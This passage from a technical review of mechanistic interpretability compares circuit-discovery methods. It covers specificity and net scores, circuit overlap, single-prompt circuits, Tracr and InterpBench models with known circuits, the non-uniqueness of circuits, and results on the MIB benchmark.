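Vaidyanathan and colleagues approach specificity from the other direction. They ablate one circuit and compare its effects on different tasks, using necessity as the previous section defined it:

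net = min(1, necessity for its own task) − average of max(0, necessity for each other task)

Suppose a circuit has a necessity of 1.3 for its own task and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for four others. The 1.3 is capped at 1 and the −0.2 counts as zero, so the net score is 1 − 0.6/4 = 0.85. The cap prevents a circuit from scoring higher because ablating it does more damage than ablating every candidate component. Counting negative values as zero prevents an accidental improvement on one task from hiding damage to another.

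The specificity gap and the net score can give conflicting results for a single circuit. If removing circuit A lowers the scores on tasks A and B by 60 points each, and removing circuit B lowers both by 20, task A has a gap of +40 even though removing its circuit hurts both tasks equally. Task B has a gap of −40, so the average is zero. The large average gap for neurons therefore can't arise only because some circuits are more damaging to remove than others.

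Every ranking method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested averaged a positive net score, but four of the nine rankings scored below zero on at least one combination of model and task. These were Matryoshka Attribution (−0.03), edge attribution patching (EAP) with heads ranked regardless of sign (−0.11), and both versions of EAP-IG (−0.10 and −0.11). A negative score means ablating the heads damaged other tasks more, on average, than the task they were supposed to explain. The lowest score for exact patching with the largest positive effects ranked first was 0.12, and the lowest for JuntaLearner with default settings was 0.21.

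Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest example. Ranking its heads by signed EAP-IG scores matched the strongest methods on necessity for four of the five tasks, but the net score was negative on three because many of the same heads ranked highly across tasks. The top heads for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. On necessity alone, the two methods would have looked about equal on those four tasks.

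Exact patching had an average net score of 0.47 with circuits of at most 26 attention heads, so using units as large as attention heads doesn't rule out specificity. Li and Subramani's near-zero gap may be due in large part to the MLP layers in their circuits and to EAP-IG, which had the lowest average net scores in the other study. The two studies also used different tasks and ablations, so comparing them can't separate these causes.

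### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap between circuits is also easy to misread. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four, with three samples for each condition. Running ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits.

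In the largest model, the edges of circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits from separate samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found only for one band, and tested the resulting circuit on every band. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, so about 97% of the benefit carried over to the other bands. Across the five models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random edges to the largest model's circuit raised accuracy by only one point.

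Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. Edges specific to one band were unstable, and only 1 to 2% of them appeared in all three samples.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a token from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Adding edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

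In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That is plausible, but the common-word circuits still left out something useful for rare words. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, 94 to 99% of the benefit again carried over, but rare-word circuits did not show the same advantage.

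The outcome also depends on which edges the researcher keeps when testing a circuit. Suppose a head has 200 outgoing edges and ACDC selects three of them. A strict test keeps only those three, but a looser and more common one keeps all 200 because the head is in the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, so it can make an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful. It also hides disagreements between searches, because it treats two circuits with the same heads but different edges as identical.

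This makes the low reuse of neurons harder to interpret, because some of the neurons that change from prompt to prompt may be interchangeable or noise from the search. But Bayat Makou and colleagues tested edges between heads and MLP layers, and derived each circuit from many prompts at once. The IOI features in Gemma 2 2B are evidence that some variation between prompts is real, because the recurring features alone did not affect the answer.

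### Explaining one prompt at a time

If much of a circuit changes with the prompt, researchers can look for a circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) try to find the edges that produce a model's answer to a single prompt. This suits questions such as why a model gave a particular medical answer, where there is no obvious task to average over.

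Finding a circuit from one prompt is harder than finding one from many. With a limit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a circuit found from a single IOI prompt recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance overall. Wu and Barez attribute the difficulty to noisy gradients and to effects that appear only when several edges change together. Averaging over many prompts lowers the scores of edges that ranked highly by chance.

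Because the usual faithfulness formula is so unstable on single prompts, they use a score that treats errors in both directions alike:

score = 1 − |full model − circuit| / |full model − counterfactual|, with a minimum of 0

Suppose the output measure is 0.5 for the full model, 0.1 on the counterfactual prompt and 0.8 for the circuit. The usual formula gives 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, while this one gives 1 − 0.3/0.4 = 0.25.

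One search method generates nine paraphrases of a prompt, finds a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keeps the circuit that scores best on the original. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 0.6 on average. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 52% of the edges to do as well.

Using the same score to choose the best of ten circuits and to measure success can reward lucky matches. Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence that luck doesn't fully explain their results. For one IOI prompt, they compared the dataset's circuit with the ten candidates, each limited to 500 edges, and found 66 edges in all eleven. If the edges were chosen at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491, the eleven circuits would almost never have even one edge in common. In a test of gender bias on 32 prompts, ablating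 gender-related features from the best-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst-scoring circuits. Neither result comes from the exam questions, where the method's advantage is most impressive.

For IOI, the "paraphrases" were other prompts from the dataset, so a circuit found from a different sentence could explain a prompt better than the prompt's own circuit did. This suggests that noise causes some of the variation. But averaging scores over a prompt and its paraphrases did no better than using the prompt alone. Wu and Barez suspect that averaging also suppresses edges that matter only for the original prompt.

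Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which the IOI circuits for individual prompts fell into families by sentence template. The same name mover head could carry different information in different templates while keeping its general role. In that case, finding the same head in every circuit would not show that it does exactly the same thing each time.

### Poor localisation or shared machinery

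Shared components may mean that the search failed to isolate a task, or that the model uses the same components for many tasks. Li and Subramani treat low specificity mainly as a limitation but take the possibility of reuse seriously. A model that can apply the same retrieval operation in many contexts should generalise better than one that learns it separately for each task.

The best evidence for shared machinery concerns attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Another, L15H18, gives 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic. This head seems to pick out the relevant words whatever the task, but Li and Subramani examined only where it attends, on 16 prompts per task, not what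 it does with the information.

Earlier researchers took shared heads as a sign of a shared algorithm. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of its heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. Li and Subramani object that circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, though nobody would expect those tasks to share an algorithm.

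For the MLP layers, poor localisation looks like the better explanation. Circuits for different tasks use many of the same layers, but apart from the two ARC tasks, their neuron circuits never overlapped by more than 0.19. Ablating a task's own neurons also harmed performance on it far more than ablating another task's neurons. If two tasks use different neurons in the same layer, treating the layer as one component makes their circuits look more alike than they are. Superposition could have the same effect inside a head or a single neuron.

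Some sharing between tasks remains at the level of neurons and features. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating another task's neuron or feature circuit reduced accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks by 26 to 31% of its normal level. The tasks may rely on the same general operations, but the drop could also come from removing many units at once.

Ablating an MLP layer that several tasks share will damage the other tasks whether they use the same neurons or different ones, so the reason for the overlap makes little difference to someone who wants to disable only one ability. It matters more for explaining the model. A head that finds the relevant words in every task belongs in the explanation of each one, but an MLP layer that two tasks use through different neurons has to be broken down before it explains either.

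## Models with a known circuit, and whether the right circuit is unique

Researchers can test a circuit search method by building a model whose circuit they already know, running the method on it and counting how many of the circuit's edges it finds.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, which an MLP layer can do. The other chooses positions to read from and averages their values, which an attention head can do.

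One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "x a c x" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph. Here the tokens determine a variable called is_x, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else, and is_x determines the fraction.
2. List the values that each variable could take.
3. Translate each instruction into an MLP layer or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
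4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The resulting model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, with 12 dimensions for the input, one for is_x and one for the fraction. One MLP layer and one attention head perform the whole computation, and the model's two other layers do nothing.

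The circuit in a compiled model is known with certainty because the compiler put it there. But the model is very different from a trained one, since most of its weights and activations are zero and it has no superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled models often have more layers than they need.

### Training a model to have a given circuit

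Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs with more natural weights. They matched each part of the compiled model to a head or MLP layer in the new one and left some of the new model's heads unmatched. Training then combined three objectives:

- The new model should give the right answers.
- Patching matched parts with values from a second input should change both models' outputs in the same way.
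- Patching an unmatched part should change nothing.

They added the third objective to an existing method. Without it, the matched parts behaved correctly, but unmatched parts often affected the output too, so the intended circuit wasn't the whole circuit.

The benchmark has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. When they pruned models with ACDC, the accuracy of the benchmark's models also changed more like that of ordinary models than that of compiled ones.

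Patching an unmatched part with its value from another input cannot reveal whether that part adds a constant to the residual stream, because the constant is the same for every input. Under zero ablation, some unmatched parts do affect the output. Gupta and colleagues note that the known circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

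### Scoring a ranking of edges

Suppose a model's graph has ten edges, three of them in the true circuit, and a search method ranks those three first, third and sixth. Precision is the share of the edges the method keeps that are in the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that the method keeps.

| Edges kept | Right edges among them | Precision | Recall | Share of the seven wrong edges kept |
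|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 14% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 100% | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Precision and recall depend on how many edges the researcher keeps. The researcher can avoid choosing a number by plotting the fourth column against the fifth at every cut-off and measuring the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right edge ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs here, and the ranking puts 17 of them in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.81. A random ranking would average 0.5.

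AUROC can be misleadingly high when the circuit is a small part of the model. Adding 90 wrong edges to the bottom of the ranking raises AUROC to 0.99, but one of the top three edges is still wrong.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network on models with known circuits to predict the circuits of other models. Its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946, but when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit had, its median precision was only 53% and its median recall 46%. ACDC had a slightly lower AUROC but higher precision and recall.

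All three measures require a known correct circuit to compare against, so Mueller and colleagues use AUROC only for a model they trained to have a known IOI circuit. For ordinary models, they use versions of faithfulness.

### Why compiled models are too easy

Compiled models mostly lack interactions, in which a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

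This is because every variable has its own dimensions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In the earlier program, the original input "x a c x" gives an output of 0.5 at the last token, and the counterfactual input "a a c x" gives 0.25. The attention head averages is_x over all the tokens so far, so the output depends only on what the MLP layer wrote. Switching the MLP layer to its counterfactual value in the original run lowers the output by 0.25, and switching it to its original value in the counterfactual run raises the output by 0.25. The removal and restoration effects are equal, so the interaction is zero.

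A patched component can interact with the rest of the model only if some operation reads both its output and something else the counterfactual changes. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a text has more x's than y's, and 0 otherwise. The original text has three x's and one y, and the counterfactual has one x and three y's. Patching the counterfactual's count of x's into the original run gives one of each, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Patching the original's count of x's into the counterfactual run gives three of each, so the output stays at 0. The removal effect is 1, the restoration effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. Few of the programs make comparisons like this. In GPT-2 small, however, the main name mover's interaction with the rest of the model is nearly as large as its restoration effect.

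These figures describe the compiled programs, and InterpBench's trained models could differ because they don't have to keep their variables in separate dimensions. But a component's interaction depends on the output in four runs, two unpatched and two patched, and training optimizes the new model to match the compiled one in all four. A component with no interaction in the compiled model should therefore have little in the trained one, at least in the output that training matched. For programs that output a category, the final check covers only the answer, so the logits could still contain interactions.

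Redundancy could also arise by accident. The third objective, as Gupta and colleagues write it, patches one unmatched part at a time, so two unmatched parts that back each other up would pass. The answer key would then be incomplete, and a method that found the backups would lose points.

The IOI model also lacks this difficulty. Its circuit has a duplicate token step, an S-inhibition step and a name mover step, but no backup or negative name movers.

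### Attempts at harder models

Adding superposition to a compiled model can change how it computes its answers, so that the known circuit no longer describes it. Lindner and colleagues added superposition by training one matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The program for counting x's still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's. The compiled model had used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number.

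Making more models is difficult too. Tan and colleagues applied InterpBench's training procedure to 30 further programs, but 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program on new inputs and one program took too long to compile. They also excluded 48 of the existing InterpBench cases because their circuits duplicated those of other cases. The largest graph in their test set has 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Each model runs only one algorithm, and Gupta and colleagues suggest training models with many circuits as a next step.

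Lindner and colleagues recommend treating compiled models as a minimum test that a method should pass, which seems right. However, a gradient-based method that fails on a model built to have a known circuit might do better on a normal model. Ordinary attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did poorly on InterpBench, where the models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every patching test.

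### Many circuits for one function

An answer key with one circuit also assumes that only one circuit is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and computes XOR. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations.
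- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, then looked for groups of neurons that matched the gates. A match had to predict the effect of every interchange intervention.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

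Some of the 85 circuits may be other circuits in the set with idle neurons added, since any subnetwork with perfect accuracy counted. Idle neurons can't explain the 159 matches, because Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal matches.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than its size suggests, but assuming that it has none would be risky.

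### Alternative circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used mask learning to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched for an alternative with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produce the right name every time when the researchers set all other edges to zero. They share only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, which is close to chance. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

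Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally contains many circuits, each able to do the task, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they ablate the first circuit, 93% of the second circuit's edges remain, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. So although the second circuit can do the task alone, it evidently does not act as a backup within the full model.

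Their smallest circuit, which reaches 86.7% accuracy with three edges, suggests why. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of names it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, it attends equally to every token. The subject's name appears twice, so its logit probably falls further than the indirect object's, which leaves the correct name with the higher logit. If so, mask learning has built a new solution from the model's parts rather than found the one the model uses.

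A stricter objective also makes the circuits more alike. With another mask-learning method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when training rewarded only the right answer, but 0.34 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution.

Different small sets of neurons can also have the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Patching 12 chosen neurons with their values from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change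 it alone.

This was more common when the model was less confident in its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. Overturning an answer is also easier than producing one, so these subsets are not complete alternative circuits.

### Accepting several explanations or choosing between them

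Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. One is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

The other reply is to add criteria so that fewer explanations pass. The obvious criterion is size, with the smallest circuit preferred, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They would rather require an explanation to account for the whole model and justify everything it leaves out, or test it in several independent ways.

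The GPT-2 results suggest adding criteria first. Requiring a circuit to match the whole output distribution already reduced the variety of circuits, and checking what L10H7 does in the full model would give evidence against the three-edge circuit. Several explanations may still meet all the criteria. That matters little to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers, but someone trying to disable a behaviour needs to find every route that can produce it.

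Chen and colleagues criticise benchmarks based on Tracr and InterpBench for assuming that only one circuit is correct. This criticism applies less to InterpBench, where training suppresses the influence of everything outside the circuit. But even on InterpBench, Tan and colleagues found that the methods that best preserved a model's behaviour were not the best at recovering the circuit's known edges.

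### The IOI circuit as a reference answer

Researchers have often used Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit as the answer key for an ordinary model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this hand-found circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. Gupta and colleagues object that it isn't completely faithful, so nobody can guarantee that it is the real circuit.

The ranks that Vaidyanathan and colleagues published for each head make it possible to work out how exact measurements would score against this key:

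| Ranking of the 144 heads | Circuit heads in the top 26 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal effect | 19 of 26 | 0.80 |
| Exact restoration effect | 14 of 26 | 0.68 |

Neither ranking contains approximation error, so the low scores come from differences between what the rankings measure and how Wang and colleagues chose the heads. The removal ranking misses seven heads: four backup heads, both negative name movers and the name mover L9H6. Ignoring the signs of the effects would recover four of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise report that different combinations of search method and metric find different parts of the circuit, and that none finds all of it.

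Scoring against this key may also penalise correct answers. Seven of the 26 heads with the largest removal effects are outside the circuit, and each counts as a mistake. But the heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, so some of the seven may contribute to the task. The backup heads are an especially weak part of the key, because a new method could get a perfect score only by reproducing Wang and colleagues' arbitrary cut-off.

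## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and what it has shown

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers compare methods on the same models, prompts and metrics. It has two tracks. The circuit track tests methods that find the components and edges behind a behaviour. The causal variable track tests methods that find where a model represents one quantity in a known algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition.

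### Tasks, models and submissions

The circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus one InterpBench model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It tests the four language models on four tasks, with arithmetic and ARC each split into two parts.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models | Training prompts | Private test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Complete the sentence with the right name | All four | 10,000 | 1,000 |
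| Addition | Answer questions like "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama | 34,400 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | The same with differences | Llama | 17,400 | 1,000 |
| Colour questions | Pick the colour of an object from four options | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 |
| ARC, easy part | Answer multiple-choice science questions | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| ARC, hard part | The same with harder questions | Llama | 1,119 | 586 |

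Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two tasks because they were less studied. The prompt for a colour question states the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the task isolates the ability to answer in a multiple-choice format. The benchmark includes only the 12 combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of questions correctly.

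Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, so two methods can't get different scores just because their developers chose different prompt pairs. Researchers find circuits on the training prompts, tune their methods on validation prompts and can check the results on a public test set. A private test set stays hidden, and for IOI it contains names and objects that appear in neither the training set nor the public test set.

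For each model and task, a researcher uploads nine circuits that keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. Alternatively, the researcher can upload a file with one importance score per component or edge, and the scoring code builds the nine circuits by keeping those with the highest scores. The scoring code runs each circuit with the rest of the model set to its values on the counterfactual prompt, then calculates faithfulness from the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the counterfactual prompt's answer. An empty circuit therefore gives the counterfactual prompt's answer rather than a random guess.

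### Measuring a circuit's size

Some methods select whole nodes, others select edges, and others select only some of the dimensions of a component's output. MIB puts them on one scale with a weighted edge count:

size = sum over the circuit's edges of (dimensions kept in the edge's source) / (all dimensions in the source)

If a circuit keeps 192 of the 768 dimensions in a head's output, each edge leaving that head counts as 0.25, and 40 such edges add 10 to the total. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives a percentage.

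Keeping a node counts as keeping every edge that leaves it, so early nodes add more edges to a circuit than later ones. In GPT-2 small, the input connects to the query, key and value of all 144 heads, to the 12 MLP layers and to the output, for a total of 445 edges, or 1.4% of the model's 32,491. A head in the first layer counts as 409 edges and a head in the last layer as two.

### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness describes one circuit, but a method produces circuits of many sizes. Mueller and colleagues also point out that people want circuits for two different reasons. Some are looking for the part of the model that performs the task well. Others want the smallest part that behaves like the full model, including its mistakes. MIB has a metric for each:

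- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best.

Here is an invented curve with fewer points than the real ones:

| Share of the model kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
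| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

To approximate each area, multiply the width of every interval by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.06

CMD = 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26

The curve falls short of 1 by a total area of 0.10 and overshoots it by 0.16. CMD adds the two areas. CPR starts from 1, subtracts the shortfall and adds the overshoot. For a method that never overshoots, CMD is 1 − CPR, so the metrics agree. Overshoot improves CPR and worsens CMD, so a method that overshoots a lot can score very well on CPR and very badly on CMD.

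When components are ranked at random, faithfulness stays near 0 until at least half the model is in the circuit, and reaches 1 only when the circuit is the full model. Arora and colleagues note that this gives a random ranking a CPR of about 0.25. Its CMD is therefore about 0.75.

### Results for the existing methods

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points between the two prompts, beat plain attribution patching and most other methods. UGS, a mask-learning method, also did well. Circuits made of edges did better than those made of nodes, and searching with counterfactual values worked better than searching with averages.

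*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists private test scores for many of these methods. The table below averages them over all combinations of model and task, with addition and subtraction combined.

| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
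| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.89 | not listed |
| Node attribution patching | 0.59 | not listed |
| Edge attribution patching with average values | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Random ranking | about 0.25 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG's lead is almost entirely on CPR. On CMD, it is barely ahead of plain edge attribution patching. The weak result for average values may be partly due to the test, which always uses counterfactual values.

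The two scores for EAP-IG also can't come from the same circuits, because a curve that averages 1.56 must have an average distance from 1 of at least 0.56, and the reported distance is 0.07. Researchers presumably kept the edges with the largest positive scores for CPR and the edges with the largest scores of either sign for CMD. A good result in both columns means that a method's scores can produce two good sets of circuits, not that the method found one circuit that does well on both metrics.

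Exact edge patching has CPR scores for only three combinations:

| Model and task | Exact edge patching | EAP-IG, blending the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| Qwen, IOI | 1.21 | 1.63 |
| Qwen, colour questions | 0.85 | 1.16 |

Exact patching measures individual effects without approximation, so its two losses probably come from combining edges that were scored separately, as one would expect if interactions between edges matter. Exact patching has no scores for Gemma or Llama, where it would need a huge number of runs. The benchmark can therefore compare fast approximations with exact measurements only on its two smallest models.

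Node-level circuits usually do worse than edge-level ones, probably because keeping a node brings in all its outgoing edges, needed or not. On the colour questions, however, node attribution patching with integrated gradients beat EAP-IG in both Gemma (1.71 against 1.64) and Llama (1.87 against 1.05). That task has only 50 private test prompts, so the Gemma difference in particular may be noise.

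On the InterpBench model, where the right edges are known, the methods rank differently than they do by CPR. The version of EAP-IG with the best average CPR had an AUROC of 0.71, the lowest of the five attribution methods listed. Attribution patching with average values, which had the worst CPR in the table apart from random ranking, reached 0.78. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations had the highest AUROC, at 0.81. One trained model with one circuit is too little to show which order is right, but the difference is a reason not to treat CPR as a measure of how much of the true circuit a method has found.

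### The causal variable track

In this track, researchers start with an algorithm and try to find one of its variables inside the model. They choose an activation vector, supply a featurizer (a function that re-expresses the vector as a set of features) and specify which features carry the variable. The scoring code then performs interchange interventions, and the score is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The tasks include RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

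The best existing method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn a new set of directions for the vector. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector's ordinary dimensions, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* provides a fairly direct comparison, because the same mask-learning method selected either dimensions or autoencoder features. Averaged over layers, the dimensions scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and variable. For example, they scored 84% at finding the answer to a colour question in Gemma, while the features scored 73%. When each method was judged on its best layer instead, the features scored higher in three of the 12 combinations, by one percentage point each.

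This is evidence against using these autoencoders to locate variables, but it doesn't show that individual dimensions mean anything, because a mask can select many dimensions that carry the variable only in combination.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the causal variable track.

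*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, combines existing methods in three ways. The parallel version averages each edge's scores from edge attribution patching and both kinds of EAP-IG. The sequential version starts edge pruning, a slower mask-learning method, from EAP-IG scores so that training needs fewer steps. The hybrid version averages all four sets of scores. On the three task-model pairs they entered, the hybrid had CPR scores of 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19, higher in each case than both exact edge patching and EAP-IG. The margin over EAP-IG was large for IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.03 for the colour questions in Qwen.

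A team led by Nikankin kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they built a circuit from them. An edge can have a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another, so they resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the largest positive scores and filled the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in absolute value. They also chose the edges together by solving an integer linear program, instead of adding them greedily.

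This team covered nine of the 11 columns in the results, more than any other team. Its CPR was higher than that of the input-blending version of EAP-IG in seven of the nine. Its CMD was better than EAP-IG's in three columns, equal in three and worse in three, although the organisers single out its CMD scores as especially strong. Most of the differences were only 0.01, because the existing methods had left little room for improvement. The largest difference favoured EAP-IG, which had a CMD of 0.14 on the colour questions in Llama, against the team's 0.45.

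The third team, led by Brunello, scored whole paths from input to output instead of separate edges. The method's CPR for IOI was 2.24 in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen, not far above the score of a random ranking.

The organisers found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the metric, and they didn't compare running times. Many entries have missing scores, but the organisers warn that a missing score doesn't necessarily mean the method needed too much compute, because the team may have lacked memory or access to enough processors before the deadline. No entry has a score for the InterpBench model, so it's unclear whether combining methods or selecting edges more carefully recovers more of a known circuit.

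In the causal variable track, the new methods added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search. The best found a city's continent in Llama 84% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 75% for the original method. The organisers want further checks before anyone draws strong conclusions from this result. A sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use.

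### The current leader

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. Arora and colleagues report that in September 2026 the edge-level version of Matryoshka Attribution, their mask-learning method, ranked first with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The improvement over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343% depending on the model and task.

An average faithfulness of 5.6 is hard to reconcile with the idea that a circuit explains the model's behavior. The last point on every curve is the full model, which always has a faithfulness of 1 and gets a quarter of the weight in CPR, so the smaller circuits must average about 7. In the TransformerLens example, the logit difference was 3.34 on the original prompt and −3.20 on the counterfactual, so a faithfulness of 7 would mean a logit difference of about 43.

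The training objective explains how this can happen. For MIB, Arora and colleagues trained the method to make the logit difference as large as possible rather than to match the full model's. It learned to keep parts that favour the right answer and replace parts that work against it. The method succeeded at finding components that help with the task, which is one of the two things Mueller and colleagues say people want from a circuit, but this isn't evidence that the selected parts behave like the model.

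### The same circuits under different metrics

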